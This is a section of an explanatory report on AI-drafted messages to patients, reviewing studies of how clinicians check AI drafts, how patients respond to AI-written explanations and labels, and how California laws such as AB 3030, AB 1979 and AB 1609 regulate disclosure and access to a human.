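Two-thirds is a worrying figure, but it comes from 20 people and four errors, and could have been very different with four other errors. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because researchers were watching. The simulation also had no group that answered without drafts, so we don't know how many mistakes the physicians would have made on their own. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. Those models may make fewer errors, but reviewers may also become less alert after reading many good drafts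 in a row.

People also defer to computers in other medical work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These figures can't be applied to checking letters, which is a different task, but they make it less likely that Biro and colleagues simply recruited careless doctors.

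An experiment in India suggests why errors get through. In the summer of 2025, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues had nine eye surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, writing some answers from scratch and editing GPT-4o drafts for others (*Editing with AI*, 2025). When the surgeons could edit the draft directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 answers.

Staff left some drafts unchanged even though they disagreed with the advice. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left "one week" in a draft because it was "not completely wrong". A patient who later heard "two weeks" from him might wonder which to believe.

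The surgeons did catch more serious mistakes. One question was whether doctors put a needle in the eye during the operation, and the draft's answer was no. A surgeon corrected it to say that some steps do use needles. The false answer would have been more comforting to read, but the patient would have discovered the truth in the operating theatre. If researchers had asked only how patients felt on reading the message, the error would have improved its rating.

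Sharma and colleagues also provide the best evidence for drafts. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers surgeons wrote from scratch. They gave 14 harmful ratings to the surgeons' own answers and 7 to the drafts that surgeons had edited directly. The surgeons' own answers averaged only about 90 characters, and one of the lowest-rated just told the patient to follow the doctor's instructions. A checked draft can therefore be safer than a hurried doctor's own reply, even if the checking is poor.

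### How many faulty drafts staff use

In live use, staff also protect patients by ignoring most drafts. In one trial that Hu and colleagues review, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Guo and colleagues likewise found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the drafts that staff discard are the ones with errors. Software checked 1,570 drafts produced at Stanford between October 2024 and January 2025 and flagged errors in 307 (about 20%). The 132 drafts that staff had used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Staff were especially likely to discard drafts that greeted the patient by the wrong name, used another patient's data or left part of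 the question unanswered.

Chen and colleagues found that a few subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts that staff used. This would be consistent with people noticing a wrong name more easily than a missing warning. But the largest of these differences was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts, so the evidence is weak.

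The software also missed errors. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, while the software flagged 36. The researchers had chosen extra drafts that the software had flagged, so the error rate in ordinary drafts is probably lower than 57%. "Error" covered problems ranging from dangerous advice to a lack of empathy or a suggestion that didn't fit the clinic's procedures. Such software might still be useful as a second check if it catches errors that people miss.

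### A sum for illustration

No study has followed a large number of drafts from the model to the patient and counted the errors that remained. If staff use 1,000 drafts, the number of faulty messages that reach patients is 1,000 multiplied by the share of drafts with an error and by the share of those errors that reviewers miss. The figures in this table are illustrative, not estimates for any hospital.

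| Drafts with an error | Reviewers miss 1 in 10 | Reviewers miss 1 in 3 | Reviewers miss 2 in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| 7% | 7 | 23 | 47 |
| 20% | 20 | 67 | 133 |

The 7% comes from a study that Hu and colleagues summarise. Doctors in that study judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for 100 invented cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. The 20% is the share that Chen and colleagues' software flagged, including many minor faults. The miss rate of two in three comes from Biro and colleagues' four drafts. Combining these numbers assumes that reviewers miss dangerous errors as often as they missed the errors in those four drafts, but they may well do better when a mistake could kill someone.

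The number of faulty messages that reach patients also depends on how many drafts staff use. Suppose a hospital's model produces 1,000 drafts and staff use 200 of them. If 7% of the drafts contain errors and staff miss two in three of the faulty ones, about 9 faulty messages would reach patients. If a better model cut the error rate to 3%, but staff came to trust it, used 800 drafts and still missed two in three faulty ones, about 16 would reach patients, even though each message would be less likely to be wrong.

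Those 16 aren't necessarily extra mistakes, because staff would have made some errors if they had written the replies themselves. To find out whether drafts make patients safer, researchers would need to compare the errors in sent replies that began as AI drafts with the errors in sent replies that staff wrote themselves.

### What nobody asked the patients

The studies of drafts in daily use measured how often staff used them, how long replies took, and what staff thought. None of those described here asked the patients who received the replies whether they felt calmer, more worried or confused. Shah and colleagues say future work should consider patients' perspectives. Hu and colleagues' review includes studies in which patients or members of the public rated AI text, but many of these used invented messages or asked people to imagine being the patient.

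Shorter writing time is poor evidence that a reply helped the patient. A nurse could save 20 seconds on a reply that eases a patient's worry or on one that makes it worse, and the log would record the same saving. Reply length is just as ambiguous. In the Dutch study, replies based substantially on a draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for those written from scratch. The extra words might explain a test result, or they might make the one sentence the patient needed harder to find.

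Length and vocabulary matter most to people who read with difficulty. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinic letters, describes a small test in which two AI tools turned four recorded, scripted skin consultations into letters. By a standard readability formula, 12 of the 16 AI letters needed a reading age of 18 or more, compared with 2 of the 8 letters that people had produced. Such formulas use syllable counts and sentence length, so they don't measure what patients understood. In another study in the review, patients seemed satisfied with AI letters that scored as difficult. A clinician who reads a draft quickly may not notice that it would be hard for the patient to read, because the wording is clear to her.

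A hospital could collect the missing evidence fairly easily. It could show staff an AI draft for a randomly chosen half of incoming messages, then ask every patient whether the reply made them more or less worried and whether they know what to do next. Someone would also need to check a sample of the replies for accuracy, because a wrong answer can still reassure a patient.

### Benefit notices and bills

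These studies cover clinicians who answer patients or explain test results. The results may not apply to staff who issue benefit notices or hospital bills, because checking those is different work. A nurse who reads a draft to Ruth can judge the advice from her own training. An official who reads a notice ending someone's Medicaid has to compare the household size, income and limit with the file, and in Florida the system had deleted the calculation. If a model reworded such a notice and dropped one of those figures, the recipient might find it easier to read but have more trouble challenging it.

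Reading each of Florida's million corrected notices for 30 seconds would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people, so cost alone needn't rule out human review. In 30 seconds, though, a reviewer could spot a confusing sentence but couldn't recheck a family's earnings.

Before relying on staff to check AI drafts, an agency could adapt Biro and colleagues' method. It could give staff a batch of test notices, some with a wrong household size or a missing deadline, and count how many of the faulty ones they approved.

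## How patients respond to AI-written messages

Most of what researchers know about how patients react to AI-written messages comes from experiments with invented messages. Patients normally see a reply together with what the hospital tells them about who wrote it. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) studied the two separately in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*.

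### The text and the label

The experiment ran at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina from late October to December 2023. The researchers invited 2,511 members of a volunteer panel, nearly all of them past or current patients, and 1,455 took part. Over three weeks, each person received three invented messages, one asking for a repeat prescription, one about a side effect and one about a scan that might show cancer.

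Each message came with a reply written by either physicians or OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The reply carried a label naming a human author, a label naming AI, or no label. The researchers assigned replies and labels at random, so some people read an AI reply under a doctor's name or a doctor's reply labelled as AI.

On five-point scales, people rated the AI replies higher than the physicians' replies by 0.30 points for satisfaction (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37), 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. About 85% were satisfied with the AI replies and 76% with the physicians'.

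People rated replies labelled AI 0.13 points lower for satisfaction (0.05 to 0.22) than replies labelled human, regardless of who had actually written them. Unlabelled replies scored about the same as those labelled human, which suggests that people assume a human wrote a reply unless told otherwise.

The text therefore mattered more than the label. The researchers found no sign that one effect depended on the other, so the two can be roughly added together. An AI reply labelled as AI would score about 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply labelled as human. There was no clear difference in how much people minded the AI label between messages about a prescription and messages about possible cancer, although the researchers had expected people to mind it more when the subject was serious.

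Physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy and changed very little, so the experiment did not test unchecked AI text. It used only six replies, one from each kind of author for each message. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and a physician with time to write at length might have done just as well. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models may write better replies. People who have since grown used to AI may mind the label less, or more if they have had bad experiences with chatbots.

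The experiment's main limitation is that none of the participants were waiting to find out whether they had cancer. The researchers asked them whether they felt cared for, but not whether a reply had calmed them or whether they knew what to do next.

### A brain scan report in simpler words

A second experiment did measure understanding and anxiety. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 803 people either an anonymised report on a man's brain scan or a simpler version that ChatGPT wrote when asked, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?"

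People who read the simpler version of the report scored 5.78 out of 7 on a quiz about it, compared with 5.61 for those who read the original, a difference of about one correct answer for every six readers. Anxiety was nearly the same in the two groups, at 3.24 with the simpler version and 3.23 with the original on a scale from 1 to 5.

The gain in understanding was statistically significant on a rank-based test, but the published averages are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 0.36 points. A similar calculation for anxiety rules out a difference of more than about 0.13 points in either direction, at least among these readers.

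The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and each earned $0.25. Three-quarters were men and 97% were white. Over 90% reported having a degree, yet nearly three-quarters scored below "adequate" on a standard test of reading health information. This combination is odd, and some workers may have been clicking through quickly.

The experiment randomly assigned workers to read different versions of a report, so it can show whether simpler wording helps people understand a report when they have nothing at stake. A patient who reads about a lesion in her own brain may spend the weekend wondering whether her headaches are a symptom, and the experiment can't show how that feels. The Queensland breast density trial is much stronger evidence about distress because the women in it were reading about their own bodies.

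Alarifi and colleagues also found that people who understood the report better were slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). They call this a "paradox of clarity" and argue that it counts against the common view that patients are frightened because they are confused. But the correlation could easily arise because people who read carefully both scored better on the quiz and took the imagined scan more seriously. Comparing the randomly assigned groups can't rule this out, since the simpler version raised understanding too little to have a visible effect on anxiety.

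Their practical point is more convincing. AI can explain what a word such as "stenosis" means, but a patient also wants to know whether she needs to worry about hers. Vanderbilt's general explanations of test results didn't tell patients that either, and they barely changed how often patients wrote to the clinic.

### Heart scan reports for real patients

In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues gave AI-written reports to 100 patients at a heart hospital in Xiamen, China. The patients had been admitted there with a heart attack or chronic heart failure and returned for another scan in early 2026. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote each report, which explained the main findings, compared them with the previous scan, described any serious abnormalities in plain language and answered likely questions. A clinician checked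 every report before the patient saw it.

The patients filled in a six-question version of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory three times. On its scale of 6 to 24, they averaged 8.4 after the scan, 20.1 after reading the hospital's standard report and 12.8 after reading the AI report.

The study had no control group. Every patient read the standard report first and the AI report second, so some of the 36% fall might have happened anyway as the initial shock wore off. Patients may also have expected the second report to help, or wanted to please the staff. Sun and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the figure as an upper limit.

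According to the paper, a control group wasn't feasible because withholding the standard report would have been unethical. But the researchers could have given everyone the standard report, then randomly chosen who got the AI report immediately and who got it an hour later. If both groups had filled in the questionnaire during that hour, the difference between their answers would have shown what the AI report added.

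The scores are also strangely uniform. An average of 8.38 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.49 is possible only if every patient scored either 8 or 9 after the scan. Among patients over 60, anxiety rose by an average of 144% after the standard report, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. Yet one point more or less on the second questionnaire would change a patient's rise by at least 11 percentage points. Scores from people with serious heart disease would normally vary far more, so another team should repeat the study before hospitals rely on it.

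If part of the fall is real, the comparison with the previous scan might explain it. The brain scan experiment changed only the wording of a report, whereas the heart patients learned whether they were getting better or worse. Ruth would probably be more reassured to read that her filtration rate was 44 last year than a simpler definition of filtration. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

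Adding context also gives a model more chances to make mistakes. When the researchers tested their system on 60 earlier cases, one report included the incorrect inference that the patient needed a pacemaker. Someone who read that at home would have had good reason to be frightened, and clearer wording would have made the mistake more frightening.

### Editing a doctor's reply for empathy

A model can also rewrite a doctor's reply to make it kinder. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, tested this on 163 exchanges between doctors and men who had had surgery for prostate cancer. The doctors' replies averaged 66 words.

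To check accuracy, the researchers used another model to break each reply into separate medical facts. They then calculated how many of the doctor's facts remained after editing, and how many of the facts in the edited reply were supported by the original.

The table compares three ways of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 14 questions that didn't depend on the patient's record.

| How the model produced the reply | Doctor's facts it contained | Its facts that the doctor's reply supported |
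|---|---|---|
| Wrote its own reply | 39% | 40% |
| Edited the doctor's reply | 95% | 89% |
| Edited it under stricter instructions | 99% | 93% |

Editing was bound to do better on this measure because the model that wrote its own reply never saw the doctor's. A fact the doctor left out may still be true. The more useful finding is that editing also introduced errors. Across all 163 exchanges, Gemini kept about 92% of the doctors' facts, and 9% of the facts in its edited replies were unsupported. Three smaller models kept about 79%, and 21% to 25% of their facts were unsupported.

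Two urologists read 163 replies edited by Llama 3.1, one of the smaller models, and flagged 32 as possibly inaccurate or invented. In 13 cases, the edited reply suggested follow-up that the doctor hadn't mentioned. Others made assumptions about the patient's condition, gave advice he hadn't asked for, or reassured or alarmed him without reason. For example, if a doctor wrote "Stable, repeat the test in three months", an edited version might add that the clinic would phone next week, leaving the patient waiting for a call that nobody had planned.

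When researchers told Gemini to be "extremely" empathetic, the share of its facts that were supported fell from 91% to 78%. Models also tended to add the most to the shortest replies, which is a problem because busy doctors write short ones.

It is less clear whether patients would find the edited replies kinder, because two language models did most of the judging. They chose the edited version over the doctor's in more than 90% of comparisons. Three patients also compared some replies, and the models' choices matched theirs only moderately well. Editing occasionally removed a reference to an earlier conversation, and that reference may have been what showed that the doctor remembered the patient.

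Having a model edit a doctor's reply still seems safer than having it write one from scratch, because the doctor has already decided what to say. But the doctor needs to read the edited version, and physicians in the simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. An invented offer of follow-up might be especially easy to miss, since it sounds like ordinary courtesy.

### Assistants that answer patients directly

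Some tools send patients answers that no staff member has read. A portal assistant could reply to Ruth within seconds on Friday evening, 61 hours before a nurse opens her message. She would not have to wait, but nobody would catch a mistake before she read the reply.

In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026) tested such an assistant in San Diego in the summer of 2025. Volunteers logged in to a test copy of their portal, chose one of their own results and asked the assistant about it. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with instructions to use only the results provided, never to invent any, and to write at the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old.

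Of the 211 people who agreed to take part, 131 completed the survey. They rated the assistant an average of 81 out of 100 for ease of use on a standard scale, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. People without a degree were keener to reuse it than graduates. The researchers think this suggests the assistant could help patients who have more trouble with medical information, but only about 23 respondents had no degree.

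The study measured whether people liked the assistant, not whether they understood their results or felt less worried. Many volunteers may have chosen old results that their doctor had already explained. The volunteers' average age was 60, and they were probably more interested in AI than most patients. Some of the researchers work for Epic, the company that makes the portal.

We also don't know how often the assistant was wrong. The team checked some answers at first but didn't record or systematically review the rest. Epic has since started testing the assistant on thousands of simulated conversations, which another AI system grades and people sometimes audit. These tests could find many errors, but they can't show how real patients feel.

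One volunteer asked how worried to be about polyps found in the colon. The polyps were benign, but one was large enough that the patient needed further checks. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that patients may need coaching to ask more useful questions. Coaching is reasonable for a volunteer with time to spare, but a frightened patient is likely to ask the same question this volunteer did, and a good assistant should mention the further checks even if the patient doesn't ask about them.

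*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) evaluated a phone app that rewrites medical notes for patients. The 54 people in the survey read invented notes alongside the app's explanations and preferred the explanation in 70% of their answers. They also answered 98% of questions about the notes correctly, but they had seen both versions, so this doesn't show that the app helped. Fifteen reviewers, including four medical writers, each judged the same ten explanations. In 19 of the 150 judgements, they thought the text contained something unsafe or misleading. Lamb, the only author, works for a medical writing company. The study gives little idea of how the app would affect someone reading about her own illness.

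No one seems to have published a comparable study of an assistant that explains hospital bills. An assistant could easily explain a charge, which might calm someone who didn't recognise it, but someone who never had the treatment needs the hospital to remove the charge. A California Assembly committee analysis describes customers stuck in "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated answers, and warns that this is especially harmful when people need help with debts or health care. As in Florida, a clear answer won't fix a mistake unless the person can also reach someone with the authority to correct it.

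### Whether to tell patients that AI wrote a message

The simplest argument for telling patients that AI wrote a message is that they have a right to know where information about their health comes from. Cavalier and colleagues make this argument and add that doctors already have more power than patients and shouldn't add to that power by hiding how they work. Several ethicists they cite go further and say that respect for patients requires disclosure regardless of how it affects their satisfaction.

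The Duke results add two reasons to label AI-written messages. First, people seem to assume that an unlabelled message comes from a person, so leaving out the label misleads many of them. Second, the AI label lowered satisfaction only slightly. About 78% of people were satisfied with replies labelled as AI, compared with 82% for replies labelled as human.

A label may also do little good. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, a bioethicist whom Cavalier and colleagues quote, doubts that a bare notice means much to patients but thinks a full account of the technology and its risks could overwhelm them. If Ruth reads that AI wrote an explanation of her kidney result, she still doesn't know whether the explanation is right, whether her doctor has seen it, or whom to ask. She might distrust correct advice, or worry more because she thinks nobody at the clinic has looked. The Duke experiment didn't test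 whether labels made readers more careful or helped them notice errors.

Labels can also mislead. In a follow-up survey, 893 of the participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, which a third put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That label would be accurate if Dr. T. had written most of the message, but it would give patients too much confidence in a message that a model wrote entirely and Dr. T. only glanced at.

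A hospital could ask patients whether they want to know about AI, much as some genetic counsellors ask how patients want to get their results. Cavalier and colleagues consider this ethically reasonable but hard to organise. It might be more practical to say who, if anyone, checked the message and how to reach someone with questions. A notice to Ruth could say, "AI wrote this explanation, and nobody at the clinic has read it yet. A nurse can answer questions from eight on Monday." Researchers haven't shown that such a notice reduces distress, but they could easily test it against a label that says only that AI wrote the message.

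### What California's AB 3030 requires

California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires only some AI-generated patient messages to include both a label and directions for reaching a person. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. It applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken message about a patient's health.

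*California Assembly Bill 3030*, as reproduced in the policy database AGORA, specifies where the notice must appear. A letter or email must show it prominently at the beginning, and an online chat must display it throughout. An audio message must include it at the start and the end. The message must also give clear instructions for contacting a human health care provider, an employee or another appropriate person.

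The law has two main exemptions. A message needs no notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. The law also does not cover messages about administrative matters, such as appointments and bills. The table applies these rules to some examples.

| Message | Does AB 3030 require a notice? |
|---|---|
| An AI explanation of Ruth's kidney result, sent automatically | Yes |
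| The same explanation, after a licensed nurse has reviewed it | No, because of the review |
| The same explanation, after only an unlicensed receptionist has read it | Yes |
| A fixed template saying that a new result is ready | No, because generative AI didn't write it |
| An AI-written reminder to pay a hospital bill | No, because it is administrative |
| An AI-written notice from a state agency ending someone's Medicaid | No, because the agency isn't a health care provider |

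The exemption for reviewed messages gives hospitals a reason to have a clinician read each message, which could protect patients better than a label. It also means most AI drafts of the kind hospitals now use need no notice, because a clinician normally checks them. But the law doesn't specify how carefully the clinician must read, so a hospital needn't mention AI even if a nurse approved the draft in ten seconds without comparing it with the patient's record.

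The instructions for reaching a person have a similar weakness, because the law sets no deadline for an answer. Ruth's clinic might comply by directing her to the portal's message button, even though nobody will read her message until Monday. The law also exempts bills, including some that vulnerable people most need to query. A patient who can't afford an incorrect charge needs a phone number at least as much as one with a mildly abnormal blood test.

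### Laws that take effect in 2027

California has since passed several related laws. One of them, AB 489, passed in 2025, prohibits AI systems from misleading patients into thinking they are dealing with a licensed health professional, according to the California Medical Association, which sponsored it. By late 2024, Utah and Colorado had also passed laws that require some disclosure of AI in health care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

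Two more California laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The first, AB 1979, bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from letting AI independently do anything that legally requires a professional licence. The law's text, as copied by the bill tracker GovBuddy in *AB 1979* (2026), exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders, automated messages about updates to a patient's record, and help with finding information.

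Telling Ruth that a filtration rate measures how well her kidneys clean the blood seems to need no professional judgement, but telling her that 41 isn't dangerous in her case probably does. Patients are likely to ask questions that need this judgement, so a hospital that wants to comply may have to build a portal assistant that refuses to answer the questions patients care about most, and then make sure that somebody else can answer them.

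The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) covers the July draft of AB 1979, a bill to restrict such tools, which lawmakers later amended. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, while Epic and several hospital groups opposed that draft, some of them unless it was amended. Opponents said it was too rigid and failed to distinguish AI that informs a clinical decision from AI that replaces one. The bill's author argued that human oversight doesn't solve every problem, citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a biased model.

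AB 1979 also extends California's medical privacy law to companies that market chatbots to consumers for managing their health information or medical conditions. This protects the privacy of what patients tell a chatbot, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate or less upsetting.

The second law, AB 1609, deals more directly with reaching a person. It applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to arrange a call within one business day. Once the customer is through, the business must also try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

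GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) exempts hospitals when they communicate about care, appointments, insurance or bills. A customer who questions a delivery charge from a large online shop will therefore have a stronger claim to speak to a person than a patient who questions a hospital bill. The exemptions don't mention health insurers, so the law may cover the largest ones. It doesn't cover government benefit agencies, because they aren't private businesses.
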